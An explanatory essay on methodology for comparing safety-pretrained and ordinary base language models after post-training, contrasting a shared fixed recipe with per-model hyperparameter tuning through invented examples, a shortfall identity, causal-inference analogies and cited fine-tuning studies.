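# One post-training recipe or a tuned recipe for each base model: how to compare pretrained language models fairly

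## Background: base models, post-training recipes and the comparison at issue

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers build these models in two phases. They first train the network on a very large amount of text, which produces a base model. In the second phase, called post-training, they train the base model further on smaller and more selective data until it behaves as an assistant.

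Much safety work happens in post-training. Some researchers now change pretraining instead, for example by filtering harmful documents out of the training data or adding documents that show good conduct. Such a change is called a pretraining intervention. To learn whether it worked, researchers need a control model trained without it. They usually post-train both models before comparing them, so they have to decide whether to use the same post-training settings for both or tune the settings for each.

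### From raw text to an assistant

In pretraining, the network predicts the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next more probable. Midtraining continues in the same way for a shorter stretch on selected data. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code, pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtrained them on 100 billion, and used another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text they can handle (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). It deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the models for post-training, so even the base models had already seen some assistant-like text.

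A base model continues text. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or produce more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step in correcting this. It keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example conversations, so the model learns to produce the replies in them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) often comes next. It trains the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

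In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In RL from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the reply, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running the code. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, splits RL with verifiable rewards into two workloads, a generator that produces replies and a trainer that uses them to update the weights.

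A post-training recipe consists of the data, algorithms, settings, order of stages and stopping rule. SFT comes before RL because a model that skips it may struggle to get a reliable training signal in RL, as Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) point out in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*.

### What the settings do

A recipe's settings, or hyperparameters, are its numerical choices. The learning rate scales the size of each update to the weights. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) call it the most important setting in SFT. A tiny rate barely changes the model, and a large one can damage older abilities while teaching the new task.

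The range in between is less predictable. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, to make tool calls. They compared two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The gentler one scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more on a suite of earlier abilities. Choosing by the tool-use score alone would therefore have selected the combination that did more damage to those abilities.

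Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion weights at a range of learning rates. They compared the runs at equal training loss, so that differences would not simply reflect how closely each run had fitted the fine-tuning data. Runs with higher rates still scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the base model. Rofin and colleagues suggest that this happens because, in a single step, the rotation grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the improvement in loss grows more slowly. Larger steps therefore cause more rotation for the same improvement in loss. A high rate may also overwrite the trace of a pretraining intervention that a researcher is trying to detect.

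An epoch is one full pass through the training data. More epochs mean more updates and more repetition, and past some point the model overfits, meaning that it memorises its examples and does worse on new ones. That point varies widely. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that its models tolerated 64 repetitions of the fine-tuning data. *WildTrace* (2026) trained the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model for two epochs on the Olmo 3 family's public instruction data.

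Batch size is the number of examples that the algorithm averages over before each update. With 100,000 examples, a batch of 100 gives 1,000 updates per epoch and a batch of 20 gives 5,000, so a learning rate is hard to interpret without the batch size. Joshi and colleagues note that large batches help steady the updates at a high learning rate. At a low rate and with a fixed number of epochs, small batches can be preferable, because the model needs enough small steps to learn the task.

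Many recipes also penalise drift from the starting model. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one model's next-token probabilities depart from another's and is zero when they agree exactly. In RL with such a penalty, the algorithm maximises the average over prompts of

reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where β is the KL coefficient. At β = 0 nothing holds the model back from whatever earns reward, and a large β keeps it near where it began. DPO has no separate penalty term, but its loss has a β with much the same role. For a prompt x with preferred reply y₊ and rejected reply y₋, the loss is

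−log σ( β × [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] )

Here π gives the current model's probabilities, π₀ gives those of a frozen copy from the start of the stage, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The larger β is, the smaller the shift in favour of y₊ needed to bring the loss close to zero, and the sooner the training updates become small. Some versions of DPO divide each log-probability by the length of the reply, which changes the scale on which β acts, so a β of 5 in one study and 0.1 in another may be closer in effect than they look.

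SFT can also include a drift penalty. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) added a KL term to a fine-tuning loss, computed on 100 ordinary sentences at each update, to protect what the model had learned in pretraining. In all these cases, the penalty is measured from the model's own starting point, so two base models trained with the same β are kept close to different starting points.

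Hyperparameter values differ widely between stages. *WildTrace* used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶, eighty times smaller, for both DPO and RL. It set DPO's β to 5. A complete recipe includes other settings, such as the learning rate schedule and the number of replies the model samples per prompt in RL.

Developers find post-training settings mostly by trial. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training is less developed, especially for RL, so they run several experiments to find the best settings "for a given base model". They tried four learning rates for SFT of their 32-billion-parameter model. If the best settings depend on the base model, they may differ between a control and a safety-pretrained model, so the choice between identical and tuned settings may affect the comparison.

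### Why researchers post-train before they compare

Users interact with post-trained models rather than base models. Base models are also awkward to test, because they may continue a harmful request instead of replying to it, so testers have to rewrite requests as passages for the model to complete. The more basic difficulty is that post-training may remove differences between two base models or create new ones.

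A difference between models can disappear from their behaviour but remain in their weights. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes transformers (the standard architecture for language models) that were pretrained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on data that lacked some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules to produce text, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact at first and then faded much more slowly. A test with natural language gave analogous results. If safety-relevant behaviour works the same way, two post-trained models could respond alike to every test request while differing internally, and further training could make the difference reappear in their behaviour.

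Post-training does not automatically erase the effects of earlier training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, an older and smaller model from the Allen Institute, after replacing a small part of the data with documents they chose. They then post-trained the altered model and its control with the institute's full official recipe, using the same data, order and random seeds. Training on a document had made its text more probable, and 89% of that average effect remained after post-training. This is weak evidence about compliance with harmful requests, because the experiment measured the probability of particular texts in one small model.

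Post-training can even reverse a ranking of base models. Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that a later checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) could do better than an earlier one from the same pretraining run before fine-tuning, but worse after it, on the same kind of test. Rofin and colleagues set out to explain this finding. Because of such reversals, a ranking of base models is a poor guide to the ranking of the assistants that developers make from them.

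Safety researchers who compare base models after post-training have to choose the post-training settings. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) both put differently pretrained base models through essentially the same post-training.

### Two base models and two designs

Suppose two base models differ only in their pretraining, which was ordinary for model A and safety-oriented for model B. Each model, together with its pretraining and all its later training, is one arm of the experiment.

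Here h denotes the post-training settings, a list such as (learning rate, epochs, batch size, β), and Y(m, h) denotes the outcome of post-training base model m with those settings. The outcome is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies, so lower is safer. The random seed affects details such as the order of the training examples, so one run gives only a noisy estimate of Y(m, h), which is best understood as the average over many seeds.

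An example with invented numbers will help distinguish the designs. Let h₁ be settings with a low learning rate and h₂ the same settings with a high learning rate.

| Attack success rate Y(m, h) | h₁ (low learning rate) | h₂ (high learning rate) |
|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary pretraining | 20% | 12% |
| B, safety-oriented pretraining | 10% | 14% |

With a fixed recipe, the researcher picks one set of settings, h₀, applies it to every arm and reports

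Y(B, h₀) − Y(A, h₀)

A negative result means that B is safer. In the table, h₀ = h₁ gives −10 percentage points and h₀ = h₂ gives +2.

With per-model tuning, the researcher lets the settings differ but applies the same search procedure to every arm. The procedure specifies which settings are candidates, how many trial runs or how much compute each arm may use (the tuning budget), and which measurement decides the winner (the selection metric). Write h(m) for the settings that this search picks for base model m. The reported difference is then

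Y(B, h(B)) − Y(A, h(A))

The metric used to select settings can differ from the outcome being compared. A researcher might choose settings by a helpfulness score and report attack success. Then h(A) is the most helpful version of A among the candidates, but not necessarily the safest. If the search in the example picks h₂ for A and h₁ for B, the difference is 10 − 12 = −2 points.

Real experiments often fall between the two designs. A recipe includes data and algorithms as well as settings, and a researcher can keep nearly all of it the same across models while tuning one or two numbers for each. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is close to this pattern. It fine-tuned different pretrained checkpoints on the same five datasets, with a common batch size, and swept the learning rate over more than forty values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², though its purpose was to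 trace the whole trade-off between learning and forgetting, not to select the best learning rate for each checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues did something similar across model sizes. They developed their recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion model and searched for the learning rate again there.

The other intermediate choice is to tune once, on a single model, and then freeze the settings for all arms. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* did this with a pretraining learning rate, choosing from three candidates on a model trained on a general web corpus and then using that rate for every pretrained model in the experiment. In the notation, this is a fixed recipe in which h₀ is h(A), h(B), or borrowed settings that suited a third model. In the invented example, freezing settings tuned on A makes B look 2 points less safe, while freezing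 settings tuned on B makes B look 10 points safer. Readers cannot tell which model the settings were tuned on if the researcher reports only that all arms used identical settings.

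## Deciding which question the comparison should answer

In the invented example, model B came out 10 points safer, 2 points safer or 2 points less safe than model A, depending only on how the researcher chose the post-training settings. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a researcher has to decide which quantity the study needs before choosing a design.

### Three differences between the same two models

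The fixed-recipe difference, D(h₀) = Y(B, h₀) − Y(A, h₀), measures how much the attack success rate changes when a developer replaces A with B and keeps the settings h₀. It varies with the settings, so it means little unless the researcher also states them.

The tuned difference Y(B, h(B)) − Y(A, h(A)) measures the change when the developer replaces A with B and then repeats the search for settings. This difference depends on the search procedure, because a different list of candidate settings or a different selection metric could lead to different settings and a different result.

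The average difference covers a stated range of recipes. The researcher gives each recipe h a weight w(h), with the weights adding up to 1, and computes

Σ w(h) × D(h)

This average is the expected change for a developer whose recipe comes from that range, if each weight is the probability of using that recipe. In the example, D is −10 points at the low learning rate and +2 at the high one, so equal weights give −4. If three-quarters of developers use the high rate, weighting by use gives −1. An average can also hide a reversal. Here B looks safer on average, although it is less safe at the high learning rate. Researchers can avoid this by publishing D(h) for every recipe they tried, for instance by plotting D against the learning rate.

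Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, define the first two quantities in almost this form for models that differ in their pretraining data. They distinguish the gap in validation loss (prediction error on held-out text) at the same learning rate from the gap between the lowest losses the two datasets allow after a search over training settings. They vary pretraining settings, so their results apply to post-training only by analogy.

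### Who needs which difference

A developer who will put a new base model into an unchanged pipeline needs the fixed-recipe difference, with h₀ set to their own recipe. A published difference for another recipe is useful only to the extent that the two recipes behave alike. A developer who would retune needs the tuned difference, measured with a search like the one they would run. The Allen Institute for AI is in this second group because it searched for a new learning rate when it moved its recipe to a larger model.

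Neither figure is enough to support a scientist's claim that safety-oriented pretraining makes assistants safer in general. That claim needs the average difference over a range of plausible recipes or, better, the whole curve. A developer that releases a base model's weights publicly needs the same evidence, because other people will choose the post-training.

Some scientific questions concern a single recipe. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) wanted to find out whether the same update erodes refusal by different amounts in different models, so they had to keep the update constant. They made six copies of a partly trained model with about 1 billion weights, continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, and then gave all six the same SFT and DPO. After SFT, the copies trained on safety text and on ordinary web text refused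 harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 24.0 points in the safety copy and by 32.2 points in the web copy.

Medical statisticians have faced this choice too. In 1967 Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch distinguished "explanatory" trials, meant to show how a treatment works, from "pragmatic" trials, meant to help doctors choose between treatments. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* describes their example. A drug that may make tumours more sensitive to radiotherapy takes 30 days to administer, so patients who receive it start radiotherapy on day 31. An explanatory trial also delays the control group's radiotherapy by 30 days, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. A pragmatic trial starts the control group's radiotherapy immediately, because doctors wouldn't delay it for patients who aren't getting the drug.

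The delayed control group corresponds to post-training A with settings that suit B, and the immediate control group to post-training A with its own settings. *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* points out that answering both questions in this example requires three groups. For language models, these are B at h(B), A at h(B) and A at h(A). With the invented numbers, they give a fixed-recipe difference of −10 points and a tuned difference of −2. Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in Clinical Trials*, doubts that investigators usually want only one of the two answers, and notes that the treatments in a pragmatic trial are best regarded as "strategies". Per-model tuning also compares two strategies, each consisting of a base model and a way of finding settings for it.

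### Holding a later step fixed or letting it respond

The theory of causation gives a more exact account of the difference between the designs. A treatment often changes some intermediate step that also affects the outcome. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin may itself act on the disease or alter how well the drug works. The total effect of the drug is the change in recovery when patients take it and use aspirin as they normally would. A controlled direct effect is the change when the experimenter gives the drug but sets everyone's aspirin intake to the same level z:

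E[Y(drug, z)] − E[Y(no drug, z)]

where E is the average over patients. Pearl ties each effect to a decision. To judge whether the drug benefits the population under existing aspirin habits, one needs the total effect. To decide whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment, one needs the controlled direct effects with and without it.

Pretraining corresponds to the drug, and post-training settings correspond to the aspirin. The fixed-recipe difference is then a controlled direct effect, with the settings held at h₀. The tuned difference is a total effect, because the search selects settings for each base model. Pearl adds that when the intermediate step modifies the treatment's effect, researchers should choose that step's level "to represent the target policy", so h₀ should be a post-training recipe that somebody intends to use.

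A controlled direct effect is defined separately for each level of the intermediate variable, with no overall figure, as *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* notes about comparing two countries' death rates at a given age. Likewise, the difference between two base models is defined separately for each recipe. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) uses a "standardized" direct effect, in which the intermediate variable follows a distribution that the researcher chooses. The average difference over recipes is an effect of this kind.

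Pearl also defines a natural direct effect, which holds the intermediate step at the level it would have taken without the treatment. Here this is D(h(A)), the fixed-recipe difference with settings tuned on the control, which is +2 points in the example. Retuning B then changes its attack success rate by −4 points, which gives the tuned difference of −2. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026) used a similar convention to compare a new training method with ordinary fine-tuning. It tried several learning rates for both methods but reported both at the rate that was best for ordinary fine-tuning. A benefit found this way is more convincing because the rate was not chosen to suit the new method, but a failure to find one is hard to interpret.

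The medical analogy is imperfect. Patients with headaches take aspirin on their own, but a base model's properties affect the learning rate only once someone adopts a rule for choosing it. The total effect of pretraining is therefore defined only relative to a tuning rule. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) similarly concludes that comparisons of optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights, should treat the tuning protocol as part of the optimiser, including the range of values searched. Tuning also differs from taking aspirin because the settings are chosen after seeing the results of trial runs, whereas patients do not try several doses and keep the one that cured them.

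In another respect, language models are easier to study than patients. The natural direct effect requires knowing how the same person would fare both with and without treatment, and Pearl explains that a trial with two separate groups cannot supply this. Researchers can copy a base model and post-train it as often as they like, so they can measure Y(B, h(A)) with one more run. However, a medical trial averages over many patients, while a study with one pretraining run per arm can average only over repetitions of post-training, so it cannot show how much the result would vary if somebody repeated the pretraining.

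### The argument for a fixed recipe

If only pretraining varies between the arms, any difference in the outcome must come from pretraining or from random variation between runs. Tice and colleagues used this reasoning when they gave four model variants identical SFT and DPO and took the remaining gap as evidence that the effects of pretraining persist.

Sometimes the post-training data is not quite the same for every model. Maini and colleagues kept the instruction data the same across arms for comparability, with one exception. Some of their models had learned during pretraining to recognise a tag that marks harmful text, and these models also received some tagged examples in post-training so that they would keep interpreting the tag correctly. This is reasonable, since the intervention could hardly work otherwise, but for those arms the comparison measures the combined effect of the pretraining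 and the matching post-training data.

The central objection to using one recipe is that the same settings don't suit every base model equally well. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, sorts settings by their role in an experiment. "Scientific" settings are those whose effect the researcher wants to measure. "Nuisance" settings must be optimised separately for each value of the scientific settings to make the comparison fair. "Fixed" settings stay constant, which adds a caveat to the conclusion. By default, the guide treats the learning rate as a nuisance setting because its best value tends to shift when other things change.

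Wang and colleagues found that a small change in learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better. They trained a model with 125 million weights on a web dataset and on a version of it with duplicates removed more strictly. The original dataset gave the better model at one learning rate and the stricter version did at a slightly higher one, on both validation loss and the average of five benchmarks. They conclude that using identical settings for fairness can mislead developers who will later tune. They also found that a fixed but very small learning rate ranked datasets much as full tuning would. This shortcut doesn't work for post-training, because a very small rate barely changes the base model and may not turn it into an assistant.

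Other evidence suggests that poor recipe fit may often be a minor problem. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of the AI infrastructure company Baseten (*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned nine models from two families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, on four customer datasets. They mainly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Using one learning rate everywhere raised validation loss by less than 0.01 nats (a nat is the natural unit of prediction error) compared with tuning the rate for each case. Two base models of the same size and design that differ only in some pretraining data should usually be more alike than these nine, so one might expect their best settings to be close too.

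That expectation may not hold. O'Neill and colleagues measured loss on the fine-tuning task, but in the earlier tool-use experiment by Joshi and colleagues, two settings with similar task scores differed by 9 points on other abilities. Refusal of harmful requests could vary in the same way. The tolerance also has limits. At three times the shared learning rate, Llama-3.1-8B failed to improve on its untrained baseline in 16 runs, while most runs with the other models did improve. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* reported best rates of around 10⁻³ for its smaller models and 10⁻⁵ for another, though these models differed in much more than their pretraining data.

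Defenders of a fixed recipe can accept all of this and reply that pretraining still caused the difference. If B does worse than A at h₀ because h₀ suits it badly, that poor fit is itself a result of B's pretraining, and a developer who uses h₀ will get the worse result from B. The controlled direct effect is therefore real. This reply is correct, but it establishes the effect only for h₀. The experiment can show which model is safer after that recipe, but not which is the safer base model.

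A fixed recipe prevents the researcher from tuning the favoured arm harder, but the researcher still chooses h₀. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, surveyed studies that had fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight model on about 1,000 examples. The number of epochs ranged from 3 to 15 and the batch size from 8 to 128, mostly without justification. They then compared two datasets of 1,000 examples under 16 combinations of settings. One dataset came out ahead under at least five combinations, and the other under at least two. They were comparing instruction datasets on a shared base model, but a researcher comparing base models has the same freedom to choose settings. Adopting an established public recipe without changes limits that freedom, although the model it was tuned on may resemble one arm more than the other.

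The last premise is that a fixed-recipe comparison takes little compute to run and replicate. Comparing two base models takes two runs per random seed, whereas searching twelve candidate settings for each model takes 24 trial runs before the final ones. Wang and colleagues completed more than 20,000 training runs, most of them necessarily small, for a study that tuned its larger models for every dataset. A fixed recipe does save compute, but a replication with the same h₀ repeats any mismatch between the recipe and the models. It can confirm the fixed-recipe difference very precisely without showing whether the result would hold under another recipe.

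### The argument for tuning each base model

Per-model tuning assumes that a fair comparison uses the best result each base model can reach. Moon and colleagues argue that people build training data to obtain good models, so researchers should judge a dataset by the best model it can yield. By the same reasoning, if a base model does poorly because its post-training settings are unsuitable, the result reflects the settings, and researchers should correct them before drawing conclusions about pretraining.

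"Best" depends on the selection metric, though, and the most helpful version of an arm need not be its safest. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower validation loss went with better task performance within one model, dataset and recipe, but that validation loss did not reliably rank quality across model families. A metric may therefore be good enough for choosing an arm's settings but not for comparing arms. Researchers can also choose only the best of the settings they try. Google warns that the more nuisance settings researchers try to tune, the more they risk tuning them poorly and drawing the wrong conclusion.

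The other premise is that tuning mirrors practice. Wang and colleagues say that at AI companies one team selects the training data and another then tunes the training to suit it, so a comparison under fixed settings evaluates the data with a procedure the company will not follow. This argument is strong where the description fits, but it fits post-training unevenly. O'Neill and colleagues say that people in the field inherit defaults, borrow rules tuned on another model, or run a new search for each job. The tuned difference is realistic for those who run a new search, while the other two practices are closer to a fixed recipe.

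If both arms go through the same search, the gap between the tuned models is an effect of pretraining, even when their settings differ. Critics of per-model tuning object that pretraining is then no longer the only thing that varies, but the settings differ because the base models differ (or because the search is noisy). The gap is a total effect, so it doesn't by itself show how much would remain if both arms used the same settings. This argument fails if a researcher tunes one arm by hand and the other by an automatic search, because the gap may then come from the unequal effort.

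A more serious objection is that tuning may repair the weakness under study. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the web-trained copy lost more of its refusals during DPO. If a researcher had tuned DPO separately for each copy and selected partly by refusal rate, the search might well have picked a gentler update for the web-trained copy, for example with a larger β, and the gap could have shrunk or disappeared. That result would be useful to a developer who always tunes with refusal in view, because it would show that the weakness is avoidable and that special pretraining data may not be worth the cost. But the same search would hide the effect from someone who wants to know how well refusal survives post-training by people who do not check for it.

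## How a poorly fitting recipe can look like a pretraining effect

A fixed recipe can produce a gap between models that disappears once each model gets settings that suit it. The size of this spurious gap depends on how much worse each model performs under the shared settings than under its own. Tuning the recipe for each model can have the opposite effect, hiding a weakness that pretraining left in a model.

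### The shortfall identity

The shortfall of a base model m is its outcome under the fixed recipe minus its outcome under its own tuned recipe:

S(m) = Y(m, h₀) − Y(m, h(m))

So Y(m, h₀) equals Y(m, h(m)) + S(m). Writing this out for B and for A, and subtracting the second from the first, gives

Y(B, h₀) − Y(A, h₀) = [Y(B, h(B)) − Y(A, h(A))] + S(B) − S(A)

The fixed-recipe difference equals the tuned difference plus B's shortfall minus A's. This holds exactly for any outcome and any search procedure, because each model's tuned result cancels out. If h₀ suits both models equally badly, both assistants are less safe than they could be, but their equal shortfalls also cancel and the fixed recipe still gives the tuned difference.

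Suppose the search chose settings by attack success itself and h₀ was one of the candidates. Then, noise aside, h₀ cannot do better than the chosen settings, so a shortfall cannot be negative. If h₀ was tuned on A, A's shortfall is zero, and the fixed recipe makes B look worse than the tuned comparison would by exactly S(B). This case is probably common because developers work out their recipes on ordinary base models, which makes a borrowed recipe likely to fit the control better than the safety-pretrained model.

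If the search used another metric, a shortfall can be positive or negative. In the earlier table, B had an attack success rate of 10% at the low learning rate and 14% at the high one. If B is most helpful at the high rate, tuning for helpfulness selects that rate, and B's shortfall at the low rate is 10 − 14 = −4 points. B then looks safer under the fixed recipe than under its tuned one.

### Two curves with different best learning rates

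Another invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Let x = log₂(learning rate / 10⁻⁵), so that x = 0 means a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and each step of 1 doubles it. Suppose the attack success rates, in percent, are

A: 20 + 2x²

B: 18 + 2(x + 2)²

A does best at x = 0, with a rate of 20%. B does best at x = −2 (a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶), with a rate of 18%. With each model at its best setting, B is 2 percentage points safer.

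| Learning rate | x | A | B | B minus A | Shortfall of A | Shortfall of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | −2 | 28% | 18% | −10 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −1 | 22% | 20% | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 20% | 26% | +6 | 0 | 8 |

At x = 0 the identity gives −2 + 8 − 0 = +6, so B looks 6 points less safe. At x = −2 it gives −2 + 0 − 8 = −10, so B looks 10 points safer. In the middle row the shortfalls are equal, so they cancel.

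The difference between the two curves is 6 + 8x, so each doubling of the learning rate shifts the comparison 8 points against B. A researcher who tested only x = 0 would see no sign of a problem, no matter how many random seeds they used.

Real shortfalls vary widely, and the available measurements concern prediction error or task accuracy, not safety. O'Neill and colleagues found a tiny shortfall, under 0.01 nats, from using a shared learning rate. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* reports somewhat larger ones in perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. On chemistry papers, one pretrained model scored 10.50 at the best learning rate tried and 11.12 at the worst, while another scored 10.75 and 10.95.

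At the other extreme, *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compared BERT, an older text model, with PIXEL, which reads text as images. It fine-tuned both to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with ten seeds at each of the same six learning rates. BERT succeeded in every run within ten epochs. PIXEL succeeded in eight or nine runs out of ten at intermediate rates and in none at the lowest or highest. When training was allowed to run longer, PIXEL reached its best checkpoint at a median of 21 epochs, compared with 3 for BERT on the same seeds. A short fixed schedule would make PIXEL look incapable of the task. Two base models in a safety study will be far more alike than these, but the example shows that a recipe's number of epochs can suit a model as poorly as its learning rate can.

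### How longer pretraining changes fine-tuning

It is more relevant to compare models that share an architecture and differ only in pretraining. The main evidence here is *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which varies the amount of pretraining. That variation stands in for the safety intervention.

They began with six checkpoints from the public pretraining run of OLMo-1B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 180,000 instructions and replies, at seven learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. For each checkpoint, they kept the learning rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the model's replies with those of a reference model.

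Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave a better model. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. A badly chosen learning rate cannot explain this decline, at least within the range of learning rates tested.

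The pretraining learning rate could be a confound, though. All the checkpoints came from one run in which that rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints had also trained at lower rates. To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Their main results are for models with 30 million weights.

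Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights increased perplexity on web text more in models that had received more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, and the damage grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. At high enough learning rates, the extra damage outweighed the improvement in the base model, so further pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse. The higher the rate, the earlier in pretraining this happened. Fine-tuning moved the weights a distance roughly proportional to the learning rate, regardless of the amount of pretraining, so the same movement did more harm to models that had been trained longer.

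Next they tuned the learning rate for each model and task, choosing among 27 values by performance on the fine-tuning task. Even after tuning, perplexity on the task itself eventually got worse with more pretraining for two of the six tasks they show, sentence inference and question classification. Perplexity on web text got worse for four tasks (maths problems, Python code, film reviews and sentence inference). Neither measure got worse for questions about social situations.

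Springer and colleagues attribute this mixture to how the best learning rate changes as pretraining gets longer. If the best rate stays constant, tuning it cannot help, and both task performance and general ability decline. If it falls slowly, the tuned model may keep improving at the task while its general ability declines. If it falls quickly, tuning prevents both declines. In this last case, a comparison at a fixed learning rate would suggest that longer pretraining does harm, but a developer who tuned the rate would not see that harm.

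In the slow case, a habit of refusing learned in pretraining could erode, as general ability can, if researchers chose the settings based on helpfulness.

A simple approximation shows why the best rate might fall at all. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* estimates the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning as

½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

where curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards in the direction in which the weights move. If the distance is proportional to the learning rate, the damage grows with the square of the rate. A model with four times the curvature then suffers the same damage at half the rate. On damage alone, the fourfold gap between best rates in the invented example would need a sixteenfold difference in curvature, which is probably more than most pretraining interventions cause. The approximation holds only for small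 movements. Springer and colleagues found that the loss rises considerably more than it predicts when the movements are large.

The study has two main limits. First, with the same fine-tuning and tests, 7-billion-weight OLMo models showed no decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the experiments don't show whether one would appear with more pretraining. Second, the study measured capability and perplexity but not safety, which experiments with toxic pretraining data come closer to testing.

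### Replications and a dispute about the cause

Other groups have found similar effects but disagree about the cause. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of several models at fixed learning rates, and at high rates the later checkpoints forgot more. They attribute this to the decay of the pretraining learning rate, not to the number of tokens alone. Their clearest case is SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. Forgetting rose suddenly when the rate began to fall, and so did sharpness, a measure of curvature that Rofin and colleagues estimated from how much random noise in the weights changes the model's predictions.

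This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion weights. It also fits poorly with the small-model experiments of Springer and colleagues, in which sensitivity grew with the number of tokens even though every pretraining run ended at a learning rate of zero. Decay may still partly explain this growth, because a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates.

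In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, some with a decaying learning rate and some without. They then searched SFT learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ separately for each base model. At 8 billion weights, the model without decay scored 0.8 points below the best decayed model before SFT and 1.1 points above it afterwards. At 1 billion, the model without decay went from 1.7 points below to 0.3 points above. The ranking therefore reversed at both sizes even though each model had its own tuned SFT rate. Part of the reversal could come from the use of different benchmarks before and after SFT, and the 0.3-point margin is small.

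*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, which shares three authors with the 2025 study, found the same growing sensitivity in models with 20 to 150 million weights. It compared base models from standard pretraining with base models from a method that steers training towards regions of low curvature. When models with 60 million weights were fine-tuned on code to the same fine-tuning loss, pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 after standard pretraining and by about 0.1 after the low-curvature method. The comparison traces the whole trade-off between learning and forgetting, so an unlucky choice of learning rate can't explain the gap.

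Other parts of the recipe may still matter. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on two instruction datasets, one of them Anthropic-HH. It compared ordinary fine-tuning with two alternatives, one that moved gradually from the pretraining objective to the instruction objective and one that mixed in a constant share of pretraining examples. With learning rates selected by task performance, both alternatives reduced the harm from long pretraining. The decline that Springer and colleagues saw after tuning therefore depends partly on how training moves from pretraining data to instruction data. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable, in OLMo checkpoints and in versions of BERT.

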